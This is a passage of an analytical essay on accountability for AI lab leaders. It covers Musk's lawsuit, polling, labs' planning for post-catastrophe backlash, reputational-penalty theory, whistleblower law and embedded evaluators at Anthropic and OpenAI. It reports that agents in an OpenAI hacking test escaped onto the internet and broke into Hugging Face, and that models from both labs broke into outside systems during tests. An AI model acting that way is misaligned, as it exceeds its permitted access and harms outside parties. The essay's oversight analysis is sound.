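### What Musk and Zuckerberg have said

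Musk said in February 2025 that there was a 20 percent chance of AI annihilating humanity, and that he had always considered it an existential risk. These remarks don't show whether he worries about how history will judge him.

Of the lab heads, Zuckerberg has compared himself least with the builders of the atomic bomb. In January 2025 he said he liked the theory that AI is "only God if only one company or government controls it", and argued that spreading it widely would keep it safe. In 2018 he told The New Yorker that the Roman emperor Augustus, "through a really harsh approach", had established two hundred years of peace, and asked what trade-offs that involved. On the podcast *Acquired* in 2024, he said Meta had accepted too much blame for society's problems after 2016, and that its brand might need another ten years to recover. He was talking about social media, and he said this before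 the verdicts of 2026.

The most confident prediction comes from Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, who said in 2025 that history "will see this as the beginning of a golden age of innovation". A leader who expects to be thanked has little reason to slow down, and may worry more about being late.

Amodei therefore plausibly expects history to judge him, since he has studied the makers of the atomic bomb and chosen one, Szilard, as a model. The evidence is weaker for Altman and Hassabis, and for Musk and Zuckerberg the idea is mostly guesswork. Even for Amodei the evidence is indirect, because someone can admire Szilard for years without wondering what historians will say about Anthropic.

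The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for limits on AI, expects a more immediate shock. He told Pillay that some of the chief executives are having an "Oppenheimer moment", like the scene in the 2023 film *Oppenheimer* in which the military takes the finished bombs away from the scientists. Another scene in the film concerns whether anyone will blame the builders at all. When Oppenheimer says he has blood on his hands, Truman replies that the people of Hiroshima care who dropped the bomb, not who built it. *AI's Oppenheimer Moment* (Torenberg, 2026), an essay for an investment firm that backs AI companies, opens with that exchange. Truman was at best half right, since people still argue about Oppenheimer eighty years later.

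### The record from Musk's lawsuit

Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its first years, when it was a non-profit. In 2024 he sued, accusing Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of gutting the charity to enrich themselves. A three-week trial began in Oakland in late April 2026.

The lawsuit made public some frank messages that were less than ten years old. In September 2017, while the founders were negotiating control of a for-profit OpenAI, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman for himself and Brockman. He warned Musk that the proposed terms could give him "unilateral absolute control" over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what human minds can. He told Altman that he and Brockman did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. OpenAI also had to hand over Brockman's private diary, in which he wrote in November 2017 that converting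 the organisation without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says that Musk's lawyers quoted the diary out of context.

After less than two hours, the nine jurors agreed unanimously that Musk had sued too late, without deciding whether anyone had broken a promise. They found that he had known about the restructuring plans as early as 2021 and had missed a three-year deadline, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026). The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. Musk called the result a "terrible precedent" and promised to appeal, according to PBS.

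According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit*, the court would have ruled on whether the founders misappropriated Musk's donations and broke promises to him for their own profit if the case had gone further. OpenAI's victory therefore neither proves nor refutes that accusation. Historians have no filing deadline, and they can already read the emails. They will also have to allow for the fact that Musk, who did most to publicise the emails, is a reputational entrepreneur with an unusually large platform and an obvious motive, since he owns a competitor.

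### Public opinion of AI

Americans have become more hostile to AI. In a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, more than 70 percent said it was advancing too quickly, including 68 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026). YouGov also found that the share with a negative view of AI had risen in three years from 34 percent to just over half. A Gallup survey published in March found that the share of Generation Z who felt excited about AI had dropped from 36 percent to 22 percent.

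Experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public is. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Discovering That the Public Hates It* cites Stanford University's yearly AI Index, in which 73 percent of experts were positive about AI's long-term effect on jobs, compared with 23 percent of the public. For the economy, the figures were 69 percent and 21 percent. Nearly two-thirds of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years.

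These polls measure opinions of the technology, which can differ widely from opinions of its makers, as they did with cigarettes. None of the figures above shows whom Americans would blame if AI did serious harm, or whether they see any difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Investors, by contrast, value the companies highly. In June 2026 they valued OpenAI at $862 billion and Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion.

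The labs seem to have been slow to notice the public's hostility. In April Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) quoted Paul Argenti, who studies corporate reputation at Dartmouth College, as saying that "tech people have never been great communicators". In May Axios reported that executives at several labs were surprised to hear of the hostility and thought AI was as inevitable as the internet had been. By September another of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) columns described the labs as "in full panic" over how much the public disliked AI and data centres.

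### Planning for the day after a catastrophe

In October 2026 Axios reported that top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through scenarios for a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). The executives reportedly thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack, perhaps one that cut off banking, the internet, power or water. A bad actor could misuse a model, or a group of AI agents could escape from a company's own tests. Many people in the industry told Curi that they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

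OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of possibilities and that it does not consider the scenarios inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi does not name the executives, so readers cannot tell whether Amodei or Altman took part. Tangermann's *AI CEOs Worried About Chernobyl-Style Event* describes an earlier report in The Economist that AI bosses feared an accident that would make their technology as unpopular as Chernobyl made nuclear power.

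The planners assumed that Democrats would gain power in the November midterm elections and then try to shut AI down quickly after a catastrophe. They expected this to be difficult because slowing data centre construction could hurt a fragile economy, and because anyone can already download many capable models. The companies prepared mainly by educating members of Congress. They knew that regulation could not pass at the time, but wanted to shape the laws that politicians would turn to after a disaster.

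This is the clearest evidence that lab executives expect to be judged, though it concerns the next year rather than the next generation. It doesn't show that the expectation makes them more careful. Curi describes an effort to influence the response to a catastrophe, and mentions no lab that delayed or changed a model because it foresaw a backlash. Planning for a crisis is also ordinary good management, as Curi acknowledges, and a company that expected an accident but didn't prepare would deserve more criticism.

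### Is the talk of history marketing?

Many critics think warnings about AI are a way of selling it, since a product that might end civilisation must be powerful. In Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026), Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, called such talk "part fundraising" and probably "a little part ego, too". Anthropic, whose chief executive gives some of the gravest warnings, raised $30 billion in February 2026. The Axios article also reports the view that the warnings may simply be honest.

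Amodei rejects the charge that his warnings are cheap marketing. He told Bloomberg Originals that the charge "is itself cheap marketing", because people share three-second clips of his predictions and leave out the policies he proposes in response. His behaviour in private is partly consistent with this, although a company can also build a brand on bleak warnings. At a closed meeting in 2026, a director suggested improving Anthropic's image with an advertising campaign about the benefits of AI, such as new drugs. Amodei refused because he thought the stakes this time were existential, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by The Information. Anthropic later ran a television advertisement during the World Cup that opened with bleak images, including a row of gravestones.

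Private statements made before there was a product to sell are harder to dismiss. In 2015, seven years before ChatGPT, Altman emailed Musk the same argument that he and Amodei have since made in public, though he was also trying to recruit Musk. These leaders most likely believe their warnings and also benefit from them, so we can learn little from their sincerity alone.

A better test is what a company gives up. In September 2026 Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow the development of their most powerful models, and Altman also spoke in favour of pacing. Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, points out that the limits Amodei proposed depended on the whole industry acting together, and asks at what point a warning has to change what a company does. She adds that the longer people take part in something they later call dangerous, the harder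 it is to tell principled dissent from "retrospective absolution". She was writing about researchers who resign, but her point also applies to anyone who hopes to build first and be remembered for seeking restraint.

### Founders' characters and regulation

Kate Aronoff of The New Republic has a different complaint, which would stand even if every warning were sincere. In *Sam Altman’s Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) argues that technology chief executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulating their companies. Her earlier New Republic article, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Wants Us to Think He’s Building a God*, says that Amodei, like every chief executive, wants to write his own rules. Jacobin agrees that Altman's rise or fall matters little, because the industry would demand the same scale and speed under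 anyone else.

The cases of tobacco and DuPont lend this complaint some support, since ordinary managers with the wrong incentives did the damage in both. But Aronoff also reports that Amodei has asked for rules that would bind him. He wants the government to have the power to require testing and audits, and to block models it considers too risky. She thinks these ideas are unlikely to become law under President Trump, while others in the industry spend heavily on politics.

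Mother Jones argues for scrutinizing the people in charge because when one leader becomes synonymous with a technology, that person's whims influence both the industry and its regulation, and ordinary people live with the consequences. This argument is convincing as long as the law lets the companies decide so much. Anthropic restricted Mythos because its leaders chose to, and a different chief executive might have released it.

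Knowing a leader's character is of limited use to people who cannot act on it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back in charge within five days.

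## Do these lessons hold for AI labs, and what would bring judgement forward?

The heads of AI labs will probably be judged sooner than DuPont's managers were, because the public already watches the labs closely and most of the founders still run them. The judgement could still come too late to affect their most important decisions, and if AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to judge them. The labs have recently let outside evaluators into their offices, which could reveal evidence years earlier, but the labs still control much of what the evaluators can publish.

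### The four conditions for a reputational penalty

Shapira and Zingales conclude from the DuPont case that concern for reputation restrains companies when harm is immediate, concentrated and certain, but not when it is delayed, dispersed and only probable. AI can cause both kinds of harm.

Someone outside the company must first learn what happened (revelation), and with AI that can be quick. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model's hacking skills, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) counts more than 17,000 actions over one weekend. Hugging Face had far more expertise than a farming family with dying cattle, and it reported the attack to law enforcement. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war*, both OpenAI and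 Anthropic had disclosed by the end of July that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

A lab may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and outsiders are much less likely to learn of a problem that stays inside the lab. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it benefits from this argument, but the timing of the problem supports it.

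News of AI failures spreads easily (diffusion) because AI affects so many people and its best-known founders are celebrities. News of DuPont's pollution in Parkersburg spread less easily. The local press depended on DuPont's advertising, and people walked out of restaurants when the Tennants came in. National reporters took little interest in pollution that seemed to affect only a few towns.

Outsiders find it harder to know which accusations to believe (certification). Few people outside the labs could assess a lab's evidence better than METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. In autumn 2026 it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very unsure what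 to make of it.

Companies can also hire the experts. In 2003 a public relations firm advised DuPont to retain leading scientists, partly so that a conflict of interest would stop them from helping plaintiffs. There is no sign that AI labs have such a plan, but they want the same scarce specialists as their critics. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, a company that now assesses OpenAI's models, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire declined, but a sale would have ended its independence whatever OpenAI intended.

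Finally, people who matter to the company must be willing to act (motivation). Customers and investors seldom punish a company for harming outsiders, and Hugging Face was an outsider. Employees and governments may matter more. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a petition asking the US government to create international tools for slowing AI development. Signing required little sacrifice, however, and Altman said that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the text. Governments have already done more. Axios reports that the US government restricted or delayed access to new models twice that summer, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. A lab that officials consider dangerous can therefore lose sales even if no customer leaves. In both cases, though, the officials were worried about what the models could do rather than the company's past conduct.

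### How AI differs from the older industries

The table lists the main differences. Nearly all are inferences from older cases, because no AI lab has yet gone through a full cycle of admiration, harm and blame.

| Difference | Likely effect | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Founders are famous and mostly still in charge | Earlier, more personal blame | Inference from DuPont, where the delay protected individuals |
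| They have warned of the dangers | Harder to plead ignorance | Inference from their published statements |
| Some harm is sudden | Earlier judgement | Shapira and Zingales's general rule, applied to AI |
| Some harm is hard to trace to one model | Later judgement, or none | The same rule |
| Governments share in release decisions | Blame spreads to officials | Inference from PFOA |
| A catastrophe could leave no survivors | No judgement | Inference from how deterrence works |
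| A rival might do worse | Leaders expect credit for racing | Inference from the labs' own arguments |

DuPont's chief executives seem not to have known about PFOA's dangers in the 1980s, but Amodei, Altman and Hassabis could not claim to be unaware of AI's. In the summer of 2026, Axios reported that all three had set out their views in writing, described cyberattacks and biological weapons as imminent dangers, and wanted outside testing before release.

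Those warnings would not settle a case against the labs, because a general warning about AI doesn't prove that a lab knew a particular model was faulty. The tobacco companies lost because their papers showed what they knew about their own products. Warnings can even help a defendant, as the cigarette makers found when they came to support weak labels on their packets. After a disaster, a lab head could say that he had told the public about the risk and had asked for regulation. This would be a better defence than the cigarette makers', because the labs' proposals include real powers. Amodei wants a federal agency that could block a release, Hassabis wants a standards body that the industry pays for and the government oversees, and Altman wants an international forum that certifies countries and companies. The strength of the defence would depend on what the lab did while it waited for the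 rules.

Official approval would also let the labs share blame with regulators. A team appointed jointly by DuPont and West Virginia's regulator relaxed the limit on PFOA, which gave DuPont an official standard to cite. Altman has said that the government, rather than any one company, should decide whether to slow AI. That is a reasonable view of democracy, and such an arrangement would also make him less responsible for the decisions. But a government review also creates a dated record that the lab does not control.

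The hardest harm to trace may come from models with open weights, which anyone can download and modify. Once such a model is released, its maker can no longer monitor, restrict or recall it. Shapira and Zingales propose a rule for chemicals that fits this problem well. A company could sell a degradable substance until someone showed it was harmful, but would have to prove that a persistent one was safe before selling it. Open weights are like the persistent substance, because a lab can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but not the copies others have downloaded. Shapira and Zingales concede that Europe's stricter rules have not yet led to effective regulation of "forever chemicals", partly because of industry lobbying.

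### If nobody is left to judge

Fear of being blamed by later generations gives a leader no reason to avoid human extinction, because nobody would be left to blame him. Suppose one project has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that most people survive. Another has a 5 percent chance of the same disaster and a 5 percent chance of human extinction. The second is much worse, but a leader who cared only about later blame would prefer it, because it halves the chance of a disaster that leaves survivors to blame him.

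No sane leader thinks this way, since he and everyone he loves would die too. But he would be acting out of self-preservation and ordinary decency, and concern for his reputation would add nothing to those motives.

Historians who survived a gamble would also be badly placed to judge it. Outcome bias would lead them to think better of it because it had succeeded. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described a related problem called "anthropic shadow". Nobody can find in their own past a catastrophe that would have prevented them from existing, so people tend to underestimate how likely such catastrophes were. Historians might therefore praise a lab for its boldness even if it had run a one-in-ten risk of extinction.

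This argument covers only the worst outcomes. The cyberattack that lab executives are preparing for would leave many survivors, and they would be angry. Courts, employees and regulators can also judge a risk before anything goes wrong, which is the only time they could judge the risk of extinction.

### Credit for racing

Amodei and Altman both think that somebody worse might build powerful AI first if they don't. A leader who believes this can expect later generations to thank him for racing. But the heads of all the labs can believe it at once, and then the wish to be well remembered makes them all go faster.

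The older industries had a weaker version of this excuse. A tobacco executive could say that smokers would otherwise have bought another brand, but not that selling them his own protected anyone. DuPont came closer to that claim in 1942, when it agreed to make plutonium because Germany might build an atomic bomb first.

Historians could read a rival's files, as they did with the German bomb programme, to test part of a leader's claim that he kept a reckless rival from winning. But they could not observe what the rival would have done with a lead. People also give little credit for preventing disasters, so the leader might get no thanks even if his claim were true. He could still race because he expected to be thanked.

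### Making delay expensive

Shapira and Zingales are sceptical of raising fines to deter a company that thinks it probably won't be caught, because a larger fine also gives the company more reason to hide the evidence. A company also cannot pay more than it is worth, which limits how well fines can deter it from risking a catastrophe. Shapira and Zingales prefer to get information out sooner and to make delay unprofitable.

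Shapira and Zingales propose that courts award prejudgment interest more readily and compound it, perhaps at the rate the company pays on its own debts. Courts add this interest to damages for the time between the start of a victim's claim and the final judgment. Most American courts award only simple interest, and many states cap the rate. Under Ohio law, which governed the first PFOA injury trials, victims had to show to receive it that they had wanted to settle all along and that DuPont had never considered settling.

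Suppose an AI lab does $100 million of damage, pays for it ten years later, and can earn 10 percent a year on its money in the meantime. Without interest, the payment is worth only $39 million at the time of the harm. Simple interest at 5 percent would raise that to $58 million. Compound interest at 10 percent would restore the full $100 million, so the lab would gain nothing by dragging out the lawsuit. It could still gain by hiding the harm from people who would otherwise sue, and a chief executive who had sold his shares before the judgment would pay none of it.

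They also want a percentage tax on settlements that bind victims to silence, with exemptions for genuine privacy concerns. Defenders of secrecy argue that it does not weaken deterrence, because a company has to pay victims extra for their silence. Shapira and Zingales reply that victims cannot know what their silence is worth when most of the harm is hidden, and that documents about one chemical can reveal the dangers of related ones. The second point seems to apply to AI, since competing labs train their models in similar ways.

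Their proposal on directors builds on a Delaware rule that boards must set up a system to monitor compliance and act on its warnings. Courts used to dismiss almost all lawsuits under this rule at an early stage, but they have become stricter with boards. After the failures of Boeing's 737 Max airliner, shareholders obtained 44,000 internal documents. When a risk is central to the business, judges may now count missing board records against the directors. An AI lab would struggle to argue that the safety of its models was not central. However, Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' access to company documents in 2025, and investors who profit from a lab's speed may not want to sue over it.

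### Whistleblowers

Many scientists, lawyers and managers at DuPont knew about PFOA, and none of them went to the regulator. "I wasn't about to go against the paycheck that supported my family," one said later. Shapira and Zingales would pay such people to come forward. Under the False Claims Act, someone who successfully sues a company for defrauding the government can keep at least 15 percent of the money recovered. They suspect that a DuPont employee would have spoken up for the chance to earn tens of millions of dollars this way. They would also let insiders sue directly where the regulator is likely to be too close to the industry to act on a tip.

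A reward of this kind might be a weaker incentive at an AI lab, because it is a share of a penalty and few laws yet penalise a company for building a dangerous model. Many employees also own shares in the lab, so they would lose money by damaging it. But they can find other work much more easily than a chemist in Parkersburg could, which makes protection from dismissal more useful to them than it would have been at DuPont.

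Congress has not yet passed a law specifically for AI whistleblowers. The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would forbid companies to punish people for reporting security vulnerabilities or violations involving AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a worker sacked for warning Congress, the Justice Department or a manager could win the job back and double the lost pay. The bill went to a committee in May 2025 and was still there in June 2026. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, reports that 22 groups have backed the bill and says that AI companies' alleged use of restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements discourages staff from going to the government.

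California went further in September 2025 by enacting SB 53, which bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law protects only employees whose job is to deal with such risks, so an engineer on another team who noticed something alarming would have to rely on more general laws. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill includes a reward like the one Shapira and Zingales propose.

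### Keeping the records

SB 53 also requires a developer that blacks out parts of its published safety documents to keep the full version for five years. This is a useful start, but five years is shorter than many of the delays in older industries. Under a five-year rule, DuPont could have thrown away its records of the 1984 meeting by 1989, long before the Tennants found a lawyer.

The rules for American presidential records offer a stronger model. The National Archives takes custody of a president's papers when he leaves office. The public can start requesting them after five years, and the president can keep some categories closed for up to twelve. An AI lab could similarly deposit its safety records with an independent archive, which would keep them sealed for a fixed period.

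Timed release would answer the labs' best argument for secrecy. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". AI changes so fast that a training method that gives a company an advantage today will probably be obsolete in ten years, while evidence of what its leaders knew would still be valuable. Some information would have to stay closed for longer, such as details that could help someone make a weapon. Leaders who knew when their records would open would also find it harder to assume they would be retired or dead before anyone read them.

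### Evaluators inside the labs

Until recently, AI companies had substantial control over what outside testers published about them. The companies approved which confidential information could appear in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about its June tests of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

That September Amodei promised evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and has talked to Hugging Face about joining them. OpenAI followed in November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. The table compares the terms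 of three arrangements, using Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Arrangement | Access | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
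| METR at Anthropic | Six staff, employee-like access | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, within an agreed scope | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |

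OpenAI can also ask for delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for assessors included time to fix problems before publication. A short delay makes sense if a finding would show criminals how to misuse a model. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend, because the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Transluce will at least give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

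OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman promised. Transluce, which is not taking payment for the pilot, says its access is not "employee-like". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but thinks the company seems to be retreating from Altman's pledge.

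Anthropic's arrangement has already produced a public disagreement. In August 2026 the company published a report on the risk that AI would speed up AI research dangerously. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR checked Anthropic's account in about three months, whereas DuPont's neighbours waited decades for an outsider to check the company's account of PFOA.

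But readers have to take much of METR's work on trust. In its wider assessment of Anthropic's research, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, so readers can see how much they cannot check.

METR's independence is also disputed. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw, and that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority at will. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with lab employees. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges is right that bank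 supervisors have the law behind them. The November review does show that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, though a mild disagreement about a threshold is a fairly easy test of its independence.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators stay permanently, publish detailed reports at least every quarter and have a clear way to raise urgent concerns. Pilots of six weeks or four months are much weaker, because a lab can postpone an awkward decision until the evaluators leave.

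A White House accord on AI may make outside scrutiny more common. Its signatories, including Anthropic, pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says that its four assessors fulfil its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. But there are no agreed standards for such work, so the companies can still largely decide how deep the scrutiny goes. An audit that only the company and a few officials can read might prevent some harm but do little to inform the public's judgement until somebody released it.

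### The risk that people write less down

The more likely outsiders are to read a company's files, the more careful its staff will be about what they put in them. DuPont ran workshops on what not to record. If evaluators could read a lab's internal messages, as Von Arx wants, employees might voice their frankest doubts only in person. That would hurt the lab too, because problems are harder for colleagues to fix when engineers don't write down their worries.

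AI labs can hide less in this way than a chemical company could, because they need training data, test results and transcripts of what their models did to build the next model. Assessors at OpenAI will also see some of this material. The records most at risk are those showing which executives knew about a problem and decided to go ahead. Model transcripts can't replace these records, which are the kind of evidence Judge Kessler relied on to find that the tobacco companies had committed fraud.

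Courts can penalise companies for missing records. When DuPont's main PFOA toxicologist destroyed his notes, the judge ruled that jurors would be told to draw inferences against the company. Delaware courts treat missing board records similarly, and Shapira and Zingales report that law firms now advise directors to document their discussions of risk carefully. A duty to keep specified records would be clearer still, because a lab could not then say that it had never made a practice of keeping them.

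Evaluators who work on site can also hear things that nobody writes down, but OpenAI's terms limit how useful this is. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can approach Apollo's staff, but Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.
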